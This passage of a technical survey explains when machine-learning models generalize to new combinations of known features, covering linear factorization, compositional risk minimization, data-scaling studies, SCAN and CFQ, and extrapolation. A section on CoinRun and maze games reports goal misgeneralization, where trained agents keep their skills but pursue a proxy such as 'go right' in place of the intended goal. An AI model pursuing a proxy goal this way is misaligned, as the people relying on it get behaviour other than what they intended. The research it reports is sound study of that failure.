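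For k concepts, the proof covers two kinds of training set. The first is a designed set of 1 + k examples, made up of one anchor and k others that each differ from it in exactly one concept. The second is any set of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, one more than half of the total. For ten concepts, that means 11 well-chosen combinations or any 513 of the 1,024. Exactly half may not be enough, because the combinations form 2^(k−1) pairs that differ only in a given concept, and a set with one member of each pair has no two examples that differ only in that concept.

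The cat-or-dog classifier is a minimal example with two concepts, animal and background. Its training data covers three of the four combinations, which are cats on grass, cats indoors and dogs on grass. When a boundary can separate the training examples perfectly, gradient descent approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Whether that boundary also works for dogs indoors depends on the angle between the shift in representation from grass to indoors and the shift from cat to dog.

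Suppose that the embedding has two dimensions, that replacing a cat with a dog adds (1, 0), and that moving from indoors to grass adds (0, 1). If a cat indoors is at (0, 0), a cat on grass is at (0, 1) and a dog on grass is at (1, 1). The widest gap between the cats and the dog is a vertical strip, and the boundary runs down its middle, where the first coordinate is 0.5. A dog indoors is at (1, 0), on the same side as the other dog.

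If moving to grass instead adds (0.8, 0.6), a shift of the same length in a different direction, the cat on grass is at (0.8, 0.6), the dog on grass is at (1.8, 0.6), and the boundary is where the first coordinate is 1.3. The classifier now labels the indoor dog, still at (1, 0), as "cat", because the shift towards grass points partly in the "dog" direction. The embedding is still a sum of two parts, and a slanted boundary could separate both dogs from both cats, but the classifier doesn't learn that boundary from the three training examples.

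The general proof derives the geometry from the three requirements. In a designed training set, only one example has the changed value of a given concept, so that example must lie on the edge of the gap. Stability makes the boundary for that concept the same whichever combination serves as the anchor. Every combination therefore lies exactly on one edge or the other, and changing the other concepts does not affect this concept's score. Uselis and colleagues then show that the shortest line across the gap joins two combinations that differ only in this concept. Changing the concept therefore always shifts the embedding by the same amount in the same direction, so the embedding is a sum. Because this shift does not affect the other concepts' scores, the shifts for different concepts must also be orthogonal.

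The converse holds in the same setting. If an embedding is a sum of parts with orthogonal shifts, either kind of training set is enough to succeed on every combination. So for yes-or-no concepts, a readout trained on very few examples can work if the encoder has this structure.

An embedding also needs at least as many dimensions as there are concepts, no matter how many values each concept has. For example, three yes-or-no concepts have eight combinations, but three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions.

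The "requires" in the paper's title depends heavily on the assumption of stability, which Uselis and colleagues call an idealization. When they drop this assumption, they can construct embeddings that are not sums of parts, yet a linear readout still classifies every combination correctly. Linear factorization is therefore necessary if the answers must not depend on which permitted training set was used, but not if they only need to be correct. The proof also keeps the encoder fixed and retrains only the readout, whereas developers usually train the encoder once on a single dataset.

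### Measurements in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Uselis and colleagues then measured how closely existing models match this structure. They tested CLIP and several similar models, as well as SigLIP (another family trained on images and text) and DINO (trained on images alone). The images came from dSprites and two other collections with known factor values: MPI3D, which shows real objects, and PUG-Animal, which has computer-generated animals against 64 backgrounds.

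The researchers averaged the embeddings of all images with a given value, such as "red", to estimate the part of the embedding that belongs to that value. They then calculated R², the share of the variation between embeddings that can be explained by adding these parts together. Perfect linear factorization gives an R² of 1. The trained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a network with random weights scored between 0.12 and 0.42, depending on the collection. Within each collection, every trained model scored above the random network.

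They calculated these scores after rescaling the embeddings so that a few dominant directions could not inflate them. In one artificial example, an embedding with no information about one of its two concepts had an R² of 0.991 before rescaling and 0.564 after. A score of about 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of linear factorization on its own, and the comparison with the random network is more informative.

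The evidence for orthogonality is clearer. Uselis and colleagues measured the absolute cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 if they are orthogonal and 1 if they are parallel. It averaged about 0.53 to 0.55 for values of the same concept and about 0.09 to 0.12 for different concepts. The random network averaged 0.32 across concepts, so training seems to bring the directions for different concepts closer to orthogonal. They are still not fully orthogonal. Two random directions in 768 dimensions, the size of several of the embeddings, would average only about 0.03.

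To see whether models with this structure generalize better, they trained linear readouts on 10% of the combinations in each collection and tested them on unseen combinations. Models with a higher R² tended to be more accurate in all three collections. The correlation stayed positive when they varied the share of combinations used for training from 0.1% to 99.9%, but it flattened where accuracy was already close to the maximum, especially on dSprites and MPI3D. Uselis and colleagues discuss the correlation without giving a coefficient, so we cannot tell from their account how much accuracy a given increase in R² would bring.

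The correlation also does not show that linear factorization causes the better accuracy, since better training could produce both. The combinations were absent from the readouts' training data, but some may have been in the encoders' much larger training sets.

Another test partly addresses this last problem. Instead of training readouts, Uselis and colleagues used text prompts as classifiers on PUG-Animal and on ImageNet-AO, a set of images that each match an adjective-noun pair. Both datasets appeared after the CLIP models and contain many unnatural combinations that the training captions are unlikely to include. Models with a higher R² were again generally more accurate.

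### Relations richer than addition

A separated representation does not help with effects that arise only when two features occur together. Uselis and colleagues describe a related result by Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) on representations in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. Linear readouts on such representations can compute only sums of contributions from each conjunction of components. In the additive example, c·ab is one such contribution, and it is zero in all the training cells.

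Kong and colleagues offer a solution to this problem for some interactions. Suppose an image generator's training data includes peacocks and rice, but no peacock eating rice. Adding a picture of a peacock to a picture of rice does not show the bird pecking at the grains. But the training data may include a chicken eating rice, and because a peacock also has a beak, that example covers the interaction between beak and rice.

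In their theory, a hierarchy of concepts generates each image. A text description determines high-level concepts such as "peacock", these determine lower-level ones such as "beak" and "colourful tail", and the lowest level determines the image. A separate module produces each lower-level concept from a few concepts above it, called its parents. The module can be any function of those parents, so they need not combine by addition or any other rule chosen in advance.

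They prove that a model that has learned this process can generate a new combination d if, for every variable z in the hierarchy, some training combination d′ satisfies

supp(Pa(z) | d) ⊆ supp(Pa(z) | d′),

where Pa(z) stands for the parents of z. Every module, in other words, must receive only inputs that some training combination already covered. The training combination can be different for each module, so the generator can learn about beaks and rice from a chicken and about the tail from a peacock standing alone. No module takes the whole peacock and the rice as joint inputs, so it does not matter that training never showed them together.

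Changing the description makes the problem easier, as when 14 is rewritten as 8 + 6. A peacock eating rice is a novel combination of animal and food, but if we describe it by body parts and their interactions, each module's inputs are in-distribution. This still assumes that a peacock's beak interacts with rice in much the same way as a chicken's.

The theorem also suggests why sparse hierarchies, in which each module has few parents, should generalize better. If every parent takes one of ten values, a module with two parents has 100 possible inputs for training to cover, while one with six parents has a million.

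A model still has to discover the hierarchy. Kong and colleagues prove that image-text pairs can reveal it, up to the order of the concepts within each level, if several conditions hold. For example, the image must preserve all the information about the concepts, and the higher-level concepts must vary enough to tell the lower-level ones apart. Concepts on the same level also must not influence each other directly, a requirement the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

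HierDiff applies these ideas to Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it in steps. It receives the whole prompt in the early steps and gradually shifts to descriptions of individual parts. A penalty, used as a practical substitute for a sparse hierarchy, discourages different parts from attending to the same area of the image. On a benchmark of 1,065 complex prompts, HierDiff scored 79.28, compared with 63.18 for the original model and 74.91 for the next-best system tested.

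These scores are only indirect evidence for the theory. The benchmark measures how well images match complex prompts, but it doesn't separate out combinations that were missing from the training data. HierDiff also used a different text encoder from the original model and had additional training on descriptions of parts. When Kong and colleagues removed the penalty, the score for relations between objects rose slightly, from 86.82 to 87.14, which is less than the variation between runs. Switching from whole prompts to part descriptions had a somewhat clearer effect, since the score was 86.29 with neither the part descriptions nor the penalty.

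## When new combinations of known features fail

A model can label the indoor dog correctly if each feature contributes separately to the answer, the model represents the features separately, and the training data includes each feature in enough different contexts. Real tasks, models and datasets often fail to meet one of these conditions, and models then make mistakes on new combinations of features they have learned well.

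### Features that interact

Adding up the separate effects of features fails when one feature changes the effect of another. For example, a model might label short reviews 1 if negative and 0 if positive. Its training data include "good", "bad" and "not good", but never "not bad".

| | "good" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| **without "not"** | 0 | 1 |
| **with "not"** | 1 | unseen |

Replacing "good" with "bad" raises the answer from 0 to 1, and so does putting "not" in front of "good". An additive model therefore predicts 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 for "not bad", twice as negative as "bad". The right answer is 0, because "not bad" is mild praise. This pattern is called *exclusive or* (XOR) because the answer is 1 when exactly one of the two features is present. In the earlier notation, XOR needs an interaction term c·ab with c = −2, which an additive model lacks.

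A deep network can compute XOR, so it doesn't have to make the additive mistake. But "negative if exactly one of the two words occurs" and "negative if at least one of them occurs" give the same answers on all three training phrases. A larger network can fit either rule equally well, and more copies of the same three phrases would not show which rule is right.

Training examples in which other words interact in the same way could help. If training includes "awful" and "not awful", and the network represents "awful" and "bad" as the same kind of word, those examples are evidence of how "not" changes "bad". Kong and colleagues rely on the same idea when they use a chicken eating rice as a substitute for a peacock. Describing the input with different features would also work. If the model's feature is whether the number of negative words is odd or even, "not bad" belongs with "good", because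 both have an even number, and it is no longer a novel combination.

### Features that always occur together

When two features always occur together in training, the data cannot show which one determines the answer, so the model tends to rely on whichever is easier to learn. Langosco, Koch and colleagues created this situation in the video game CoinRun (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

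Researchers trained an agent, a neural network that chooses actions and receives rewards for some of them. The agent started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every level. In testing, the coin could be anywhere within reach. A coin in the middle of a level was a novel combination because the agent had seen coins and the middles of levels in training, but never together. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

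Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent keeps its skills but applies them to the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. A success rate alone can hide the difference, because an agent that runs to the right will often pick up a coin on the way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The 3.63-point gap may come from the standard agent's better avoidance of monsters and lava.

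When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often in testing. This helped, but it made a coin in the middle of a level a rare in-distribution input rather than a novel combination. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) is better evidence that variety helps with combinations still unseen. In training, coins appeared only in the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

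The amount of variety needed depends on the task. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a piece of cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner. As they enlarged this region, the agent did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but it kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. An agent can therefore still learn to follow a proxy, such as the corner, that doesn't predict the reward perfectly.

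An agent can confuse two visual features in the same way. In another maze, the reward in training was always a yellow diagonal line, so colour and shape identified it equally well. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This test did not only recombine known features, because it also introduced a new shape and a new colour for the target. But it shows that the agent relied mostly on colour, although nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape.

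### Waterbirds with a missing group

In CoinRun, the training data fit both the right rule and the wrong one. The Waterbirds dataset, which shows water birds and land birds on water and land backgrounds, can be used to test an easier case. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) removed one of the four combinations of bird and background from training and kept all four in testing. When water birds on land are missing, for example, training still includes land birds on both backgrounds, which is evidence that the background does not determine the bird.

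They repeated the test, leaving each group out of training in turn. The table shows the accuracy on the worst of the four groups, averaged over these tests, next to the accuracy when training included all four groups.

| Training method | All groups in training | One group missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.3% | 43.0% |
| Group DRO | 87.3% | 42.3% |
| Compositional risk minimization | 86.0% | 78.7% |

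Group DRO gives more weight to whichever training group currently has the highest loss. This works well when a group is rare, but when a group is absent from the training data, Group DRO does no better than ordinary training. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training fell from 68.0% to 7.5% when a group was missing.

Compositional risk minimization uses the same arithmetic as the additive example, but it adds scores inside the model instead of adding answers. Mahajan and colleagues assume that the probability density of a picture x, given its bird and background, has the form

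p(x | bird, background) = exp(−E₁(x, bird) − E₂(x, background)) / Z.

E₁ measures how badly the picture fits the bird, E₂ how badly it fits the background, and Z makes the total probability equal to 1. They call this an *additive energy distribution*. The bird and the background can affect the same pixels in complicated ways, as long as the logarithm of the density splits into these parts. Up to a constant, the log density for water birds on land then equals

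land birds on land − land birds on water + water birds on water.

The three training groups thus determine the density of the fourth. But an ordinary classifier trained to recognize the groups would give water birds on land a probability of zero, because that group never occurred in training. Mahajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four round clouds of points centred on the corners of a square. A classifier trained on three of the clouds divides the plane into three regions, so it assigns points in the fourth cloud to the wrong groups.

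Their method first trains a network to recognize the bird and the background together, with separate scores for each. It then treats all four groups as equally likely and calculates from the training data how much to adjust each group's score. When they skipped this calculation and kept the adjustments learned in training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 78.7% to 55.7%.

The method needs labels for the background as well as the bird, and it can only recover some combinations. Mahajan and colleagues encode each group as a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each value that is present. A missing group is recoverable if its list is a weighted sum of the lists for the training groups, where the weights add up to 1 and can be negative. They call the set of such groups the *discrete affine hull*, and prove that the training data do not determine anything outside it.

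If training includes only water birds on water and land birds on land, the hull contains just those two groups. No choice of weights produces a water bird on land, because the weight on "water bird" always equals the weight on "water". This is the formal version of the CoinRun problem. If training includes three of the four groups, the hull contains all four. The Waterbirds training data therefore contained the needed information, but ordinary training failed to use it.

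### Factors that models fail to separate

The other possible weak point is the model's representation. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested how well image networks separate the factors behind a picture. They trained more than 2,000 models using 17 approaches. Four learned a representation with few or no labels, ten trained an ordinary network with labels, and three started from a network already trained on ImageNet.

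Each model had to predict the factors of a picture, such as the position and size of an object. The pictures came from four datasets. dSprites has simple flat shapes, Shapes3D has solid shapes in a coloured room, and MPI3D has photographs of objects on a robot arm. CelebGlow, which Schott and colleagues created for the study, has artificial faces that vary in smile, age and hair colour.

They divided each collection into training and test pictures in four ways, with about 30% for training. In the random split, both sets covered the same range. In the composition split, the training set included every value but left out certain combinations. On MPI3D, for example, every training picture had the arm at one of the lowest six of 40 settings on at least one of two axes, and every test picture had it above those six on both axes. The interpolation split left gaps within the range of each factor,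 and the extrapolation split left out the highest values. The last two splits therefore test new values of a familiar factor.

Schott and colleagues scored the models with R², which here is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the factor. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. These are the results for a 50-layer ResNet trained from scratch with labels.

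| Pictures | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dSprites** | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| **Shapes3D** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| **CelebGlow** | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| **MPI3D** | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

(The random score on dSprites is below 1 partly because some rotated shapes look identical, such as a square turned by 90 degrees.)

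On dSprites and CelebGlow, this network did worse on new combinations than on new values within the familiar range, so new combinations were not reliably easier. The comparison depends on how much each split leaves out, but it is a reason not to rank the classes of input by difficulty.

The datasets also differed widely in difficulty. Schott and colleagues suggest that Shapes3D is easy because the floor, the wall and the object are always in about the same place, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot. On MPI3D, the network has to find the arm before it can read anything about the object. Computer-generated versions of the MPI3D scenes gave similar results to the photographs, so the use of photographs did not explain the difficulty.

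None of the 17 approaches solved composition on MPI3D. The best score was 0.49, from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and three approaches scored below zero. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet raised the 50-layer ResNet's extrapolation score on MPI3D from 0.22 to 0.54, but its composition score changed only from 0.26 to 0.24. These networks are small and old by current standards, so their scores are a weak guide to what models can do now.

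Schott and colleagues then examined test images in which only one factor had a new value. The models got that factor wrong but usually predicted the others nearly as well as in the random split, although with more variation between models. For instance, a model could still locate a heart that was larger than any in training.

On the new factor, the models' predictions were usually too close to the training average instead of continuing the trend. To measure this, each prediction's distance from the training average was divided by the true value's distance from that average. For example, if the training sizes average 3 and the true size is 9, a prediction of 5 gives (5 − 3)/(9 − 3), or about 0.33. Most ratios were between 0 and 1, which means the predictions fell between the training average and the true value. Different types of network also made similar mistakes. On three of the four collections,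 the correlation between the predictions of any two models was at least 0.57.

A further test suggests that the problem lies in the representation. Schott and colleagues trained a small network on the true values of the factors instead of on pictures, and it scored above 0.99 on every split. The final step could therefore handle new combinations when it received the factors already separated. Methods designed to separate the factors did no better overall than ordinary training with labels, but among these methods, models that separated the factors more cleanly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.63).

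### More data or more combinations

Two studies seem to disagree about whether more training data helps models handle new combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, report that the variety of combinations matters rather than the number of pictures. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, report that ordinary networks succeed when researchers scale up the data and the model.

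Uselis and colleagues trained image networks to recognize two features at once, such as colour and shape. Each feature has n values, and training includes k combinations for each value. With n = 3 and k = 2, for example, a network sees six of the nine combinations. The networks were close to 100% accurate on combinations from training, but accuracy on unseen ones dropped by between 27% and 95%, depending on the feature. In every dataset, accuracy dropped much less for at least one feature than for the rest. The researchers gave the networks favourable conditions, including choosing the best version of each network by its score on the test set.

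One experiment tested the effect of quantity with n = 3 and k = 1 by increasing the number of pictures fourfold, to 120,000 in some collections. Accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. This is weaker evidence about data in general than it first appears, because with k = 1 each colour occurs with only one shape. A network that labels every square "red" may therefore make no mistakes in training, and more red squares cannot correct it.

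Training on more combinations did help. Networks trained on fewer than 10% of the combinations learned features that barely distinguished the values and did no better than chance on unseen pairs. Between about 25% and 75%, accuracy on unseen pairs reached 60% to 80%. Above 75%, it passed 90% on most collections, and the internal features came close to being a sum of one part for each value. At 25%, a simple classifier trained on all the combinations could already read both features from the network, although the information did not yet have the structure that new combinations require.

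Uselis and colleagues prove that if the features already add up in this way, two combinations per value are enough to train a linear classifier to label every other combination correctly, provided that the combinations link all the values, as in the additive case. A network trained from scratch must also learn the additive structure, which took far more than two combinations per value in their experiments.

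Redhardt and colleagues used artificial tasks instead of pictures. In each task, a small network turns one list of numbers into another, and its weights are a sum of K modules chosen from M. Choosing 3 of 16 modules gives 560 possible sets, and varying the strength of each module gives many more tasks. A second, ordinary network receives an input and a description of the task, and has to produce the right output for tasks left out of training.

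The network did better as the number of possible tasks grew, even when the same share of them was missing from training. The number of training tasks it needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks also did better if they had enough data, although they had more capacity to memorize the training tasks. Redhardt and colleagues suggest this may be because the general solution becomes much simpler than the memorized one as M increases. Memorizing every task takes a number of neurons that grows exponentially with the number of modules in each task. They prove that a network can compute all the tasks to a given accuracy with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with M.

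The way the task was described to the network made little difference. With 3 of 16 modules, R² on unseen tasks was between 0.95 and 1.00 for all six descriptions tested, including a set of worked examples and a sentence that names the modules. Some of the descriptions scrambled the information about the modules, but in successful networks a linear readout could recover it from the internal features.

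The result still depends on which tasks training covers. In *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, the first version of the paper, Redhardt and colleagues report that networks failed if a module was absent from training or if one group of modules never appeared together with the rest. In the second case, they prove that no type of network can be guaranteed to succeed, because different sets of modules can produce the same training data. Modules that appeared rarely also lowered the score noticeably, but a few very common modules did no harm. The researchers conclude that only some kinds of scaling work, and the revised title has "can lead" in place of "leads."

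The findings of the two studies are therefore more compatible than their headlines suggest. Redhardt and colleagues scale the data by adding new combinations, which is what Uselis and colleagues call diversity. In the experiment where more pictures didn't help, the training set was disconnected, and Redhardt and colleagues also found that training fails on such sets. Neither study shows a network succeeding when its training data don't determine the right rule.

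The studies differ on how much coverage a network needs. Uselis and colleagues got accuracy above 90% only with more than three quarters of the combinations, while Redhardt and colleagues held out as many as 99.9% of the tasks in some experiments. They probably differ partly because the number of combinations matters as well as the share. Holding out 99.9% of a million tasks still leaves 1,000 for training, while three quarters of a ten-by-ten grid is only 75 combinations.

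*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) supports this explanation. A robot learned to follow commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. It always trained on a third of the possible commands and was tested on the rest. With 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, it trained on 60 commands and succeeded on 85.1% of the unseen ones. With 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns, it trained on only 16 commands, and its success on unseen ones fell to 29%. It did equally well on the training commands in both cases.

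The networks in Uselis and colleagues' study also had to extract the features from pictures, while those in the other study received a description of the task. The type of input may account for some of the remaining difference, but neither study isolates its effect.

Theory suggests that training data need not include most combinations. For additive energy distributions, Mahajan and colleagues prove that the number of randomly chosen groups (combinations of attribute values) needed to recover all the others grows almost linearly with the number of attributes and the number of values for each. With five attributes of ten values each, their formula gives roughly 3,000 of the 100,000 groups for a 95% chance of success. However, the theorem assumes that the number of values is large, that the model has the additive form, and that it fits the training distribution perfectly.

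Real datasets don't sample combinations at random. Uselis and colleagues counted which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, and found that most of the pairs never did. "Melted apple", for example, is rare or missing. Such a dataset can grow very large by adding more pictures of common pairs. Redhardt and colleagues add that nobody knows the process that generates most real data, so it is hard to say which training set would cover it.

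Models pretrained on large datasets do have an advantage. Uselis and colleagues estimated the part of CLIP and DINOv2 representations that belongs to each feature value, using only two combinations per value. The better of the two models then exceeded 90% accuracy on some features, such as colour, orientation and background, but neither model did so on every feature. Classifiers trained on pretrained models' representations beat networks trained from scratch, and they improved when training included more combinations.

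Image generators have a related problem. Redhardt and colleagues asked four of them for pictures such as a panda with melons for eyes and a Hawaiian shirt, and had another model judge the results. The generators succeeded more often on kinds of prompts whose parts a linear readout could better recover from the generators' internal features. How well the readout recovered the parts accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success, depending on the generator. This correlation doesn't show that better recovery causes success, since harder prompts might lower both.

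### SCAN and CFQ

In 2018, Lake and Baroni introduced SCAN, a language benchmark in which a network has to translate simple commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes two steps. In its best-known test, the training data include "jump" only as a command on its own, but include other verbs in many combinations. Their best network correctly translated only about 1% of the new commands containing "jump". In CFQ, which Keysers and colleagues introduced in 2020, a model has to turn questions into database queries. Its hardest splits keep the individual parts about equally common in training and testing but make their combinations as different as possible. Networks that scored above 95% on a random split scored below 20% on these.

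More data and larger models gave mixed results at first. *-CFQ* (2020), which extends CFQ to larger training sets, reports that new combinations remained difficult at every training set size, although more data kept reducing errors. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes experiments on similar translation tasks in which Qiu and colleagues (2022) found that larger language models retrained on the task did no better on new combinations than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. When the models were instead given examples in the prompt, performance improved with model size, but smaller retrained models still did better.

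Scores on both tests have since risen a great deal. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues scored at least 99% on every split of SCAN by giving a large language model 14 worked examples and prompting it to break each command into simpler ones. Drozdov and colleagues adapted the method to CFQ and averaged 95% on its hardest splits. But these results do not show that a network can learn the skill from SCAN's training set alone. Large language models are trained on web text that contains "jump" in many sentences, so "jump twice" is hardly a novel combination for them.

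## New features and new styles

A model has no training examples of a new feature, so its response to that feature is a side effect of what it learned for other purposes. The harm this causes depends partly on the way the feature is new.

Suppose the training photographs show cats of many sizes, and a test photograph shows a cat larger than any of them. The cat's size is a new value of a known factor. The training data contain evidence about how size affects the answer, although the pattern may not continue outside the range of sizes seen in training.

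The pencil sketch is a harder case for a classifier trained only on photographs. The medium never varied in training, so the sketch introduces a new factor.

Now suppose that training also includes sketches of cats, and the test picture is a sketch of a dog. This is a novel combination, because sketches and dogs both occurred in training, though never together. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on this case and on styles it had never seen, and found that this case can be slightly harder.

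### Values outside the training range

In *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020) measured how accuracy changes as the values of known factors move away from the training range. They used visual analogies, in which a network sees objects A, B and C and must pick the object D that differs from C as B differs from A. The objects were green squares that varied in size, brightness, and horizontal and vertical position, with 42 levels for each factor. In training, every factor stayed within its lowest seven levels. The test problems came from five further regions, each seven levels higher than the last.

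An ordinary network solved 94.8% of problems in the training region, 23.9% in the region next to it and 16.7% in the farthest one. With seven candidates for D, guessing would solve 14.3%. Schott and colleagues' networks also did badly beyond the training range, where their predictions stayed too close to the training average.

Webb and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by normalizing the network's learned features within each problem. For each feature, they subtracted its average over the four objects and divided the result by its standard deviation. Suppose a feature equals the size of the square, and a training problem has sizes 1, 3, 4 and 6. The average is 3.5, and the differences from it are −2.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. A test problem with sizes 36, 38, 39 and 41 has the same differences, so after normalization the rest of the network receives the same numbers as in training.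 Tripling all the sizes doesn't change the normalized values either, because it triples both the differences and the standard deviation. Like writing 14 as 8 + 6, normalization replaces a new value with a relation that occurred in training.

With normalization, accuracy was 99.1% in the training region, 77.0% in the next and 61.6% in the farthest, so the method doesn't fully solve the problem. The network normalizes its own features, and these may not stay linear in size once the squares are larger than any in training. The method also requires someone to know which objects belong together. Normalizing over groups of five, which mixed objects from neighbouring problems, reduced accuracy to 41.5% in the region next to training and to 55.3% even in the training region.

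### Untrained weights

A wholly new factor offers no trend to continue. The simplest way for it to cause a mistake is through a weight that training never adjusted. Suppose the cat-or-dog classifier computes the score

score = 2x₁ + w₃x₃

and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. (It also has a feature x₂ for the background, with a weight of zero.) The feature x₁ is 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The feature x₃ is 1 if the picture consists of pencil strokes and 0 otherwise, so it is 0 in every training photograph.

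Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. With the usual loss for classification, the slope for w₃ on one example is (p − y) · x₃, where p is the probability the model gives to "cat", and y is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. Since x₃ is 0 in every training example, the slope is always 0, and w₃ keeps the random value it had before training.

If that value is −3, the classifier still labels every photograph correctly. But a sketch of a cat scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the classifier calls it a dog. A sketch of a dog scores −5 and gets the right label, but only because the classifier calls every sketch a dog. A starting value of +3 would make it call every sketch a cat. The classifier labels both kinds of sketch correctly when w₃ is between −2 and 2.

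*Weight decay*, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each step, even weights for which the data provide no signal. If each step shrinks w₃ by 0.1%, the weight rises from −3 to above −2 after about 400 steps, and the classifier then labels cat sketches correctly. As training continues, w₃ approaches zero and pencil strokes stop affecting the score.

Starting weights are usually much smaller than 3, so one untrained weight rarely matters much. But a new style can activate many unused features at once, and their random contributions add up. If a drawing activates 10,000 of them, each with an independent random weight with a standard deviation of 0.03, the standard deviation of their total is 3.

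Weight decay is less reliable when a feature was always on in training rather than always off. Suppose every training photograph has some camera grain, so the feature for grain is always 1. Its weight then has the same effect as the constant term in the score, and the training data determine only the total of the two. If weight decay applies to both, it splits the total equally between them, because an equal split minimizes the sum of their squares. A sketch has no grain, so its score loses half of that total.

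### Missing and misleading cues

A model can also fail because a new style removes features that the model has learned to weight well. Suppose a classifier gives 3 points for fur and 1 point for a cat's outline, and answers "cat" if the total is above 2. A photograph of a cat with both features scores 4. A sketch with a clear outline but no fur scores 1, so the classifier rejects it. More training on photographs may not change this, because fur is a reliable clue in photographs.

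Texture is the best-known example. Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape, and later papers often cite this to explain why such networks do badly on drawings. People can recognize a cat from a few lines, so the outline contains enough information, but a model that could identify cats by their fur during training may not have learned to use the outline.

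A new style can also trigger features that the model uses for something else. For example, pencil hatching on a cat's side might activate a detector for wire mesh. The weights on that detector are well trained, but its output is misleading here.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces artificial distortions that produce both problems. Two of them destroy much of a picture's texture by cutting it into shifted strips or bent vertical lines. Another rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small pictures of other things, each chosen to match the colour of the area it replaces. A model that reacts to individual tiles will find many objects, none of which is the right answer. To label the mosaic correctly, it has to combine information from the whole picture.

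A single sketch can activate untrained weights, lack the expected texture and trigger the wrong detectors all at once, so a drop in accuracy on a new style isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

### When new features do no harm

In many cases a new feature shouldn't matter. Aaronson and colleagues imagine a network trained to tell cats from dogs on pictures whose top-left pixel always happens to be red, then given a picture whose top-left pixel is yellow. Nobody expects this change to cause a mistake, but the training data don't rule one out. The rules "look at the animal" and "look at the animal, but swap the labels if the top-left pixel is yellow" both fit every training picture. The second rule, an exclusive or of animal and pixel, mislabels every picture with a yellow top-left pixel.

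Aaronson and colleagues propose that learners should favour *sparse* rules, which depend on few features. Their theorem describes when a sparse rule will keep working. Suppose each input has n features, the true rule f depends on at most k of them, and the learner considers only rules that depend on at most k. For a learned rule h, let A be the set of features that f or h uses. There are then at most 2k features in A. The theorem requires

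m ≥ C · [(VC(H_k) + k log n) / ε] · log(1/(δε))

training examples, where H_k is the class of rules available on any k chosen features. With probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule that fits the training set then has an error of at most ε on every test distribution that gives the features in A the same joint distribution as in training. All the other features can change in any way, including by taking values that never occurred in training.

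The term k log n arises because the learner doesn't know in advance which features matter. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles it.

The rules h and f use only the features in A, so whether they agree on an input depends only on those features. If those features have the same distribution in training and testing, h and f disagree equally often in both. The earlier bound for learning without a shift then limits the error in testing as well as in training.

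For the rule "look at the animal", A contains only the animal, so the guarantee covers pictures with a yellow pixel as long as the proportions of cats and dogs stay the same. For the rule that swaps the labels, A also contains the pixel, whose distribution has changed, so the theorem correctly offers no guarantee for this rule, which fails. The guarantee therefore requires the features in both the true rule and the learned rule to keep their distribution.

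In the example, a preference for sparse rules favours "look at the animal", which uses one feature instead of two. That preference doesn't help when two rules are equally sparse. If fur and outline each identify the animal perfectly in the training photographs, a rule based on fur is as sparse as one based on outline. A sketch keeps the outline but not the fur, so only the outline rule will work on it.

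The theorem also doesn't cover new combinations of relevant features, because its condition concerns the joint distribution of the features in A. In the "not bad" example, the right answer depends on both words, so both belong to A whatever the model has learned. "Not" and "bad" could each be as frequent in testing as in training, but if "not bad" appears for the first time in testing, their joint distribution has changed. In the indoor dog example, the background doesn't affect the right answer, so it belongs to A only if the learned rule uses it. Indoor dogs don't affect the guarantee if the rule ignores the background, but the guarantee no longer applies if the rule is "indoors means cat; on grass, look at the animal".

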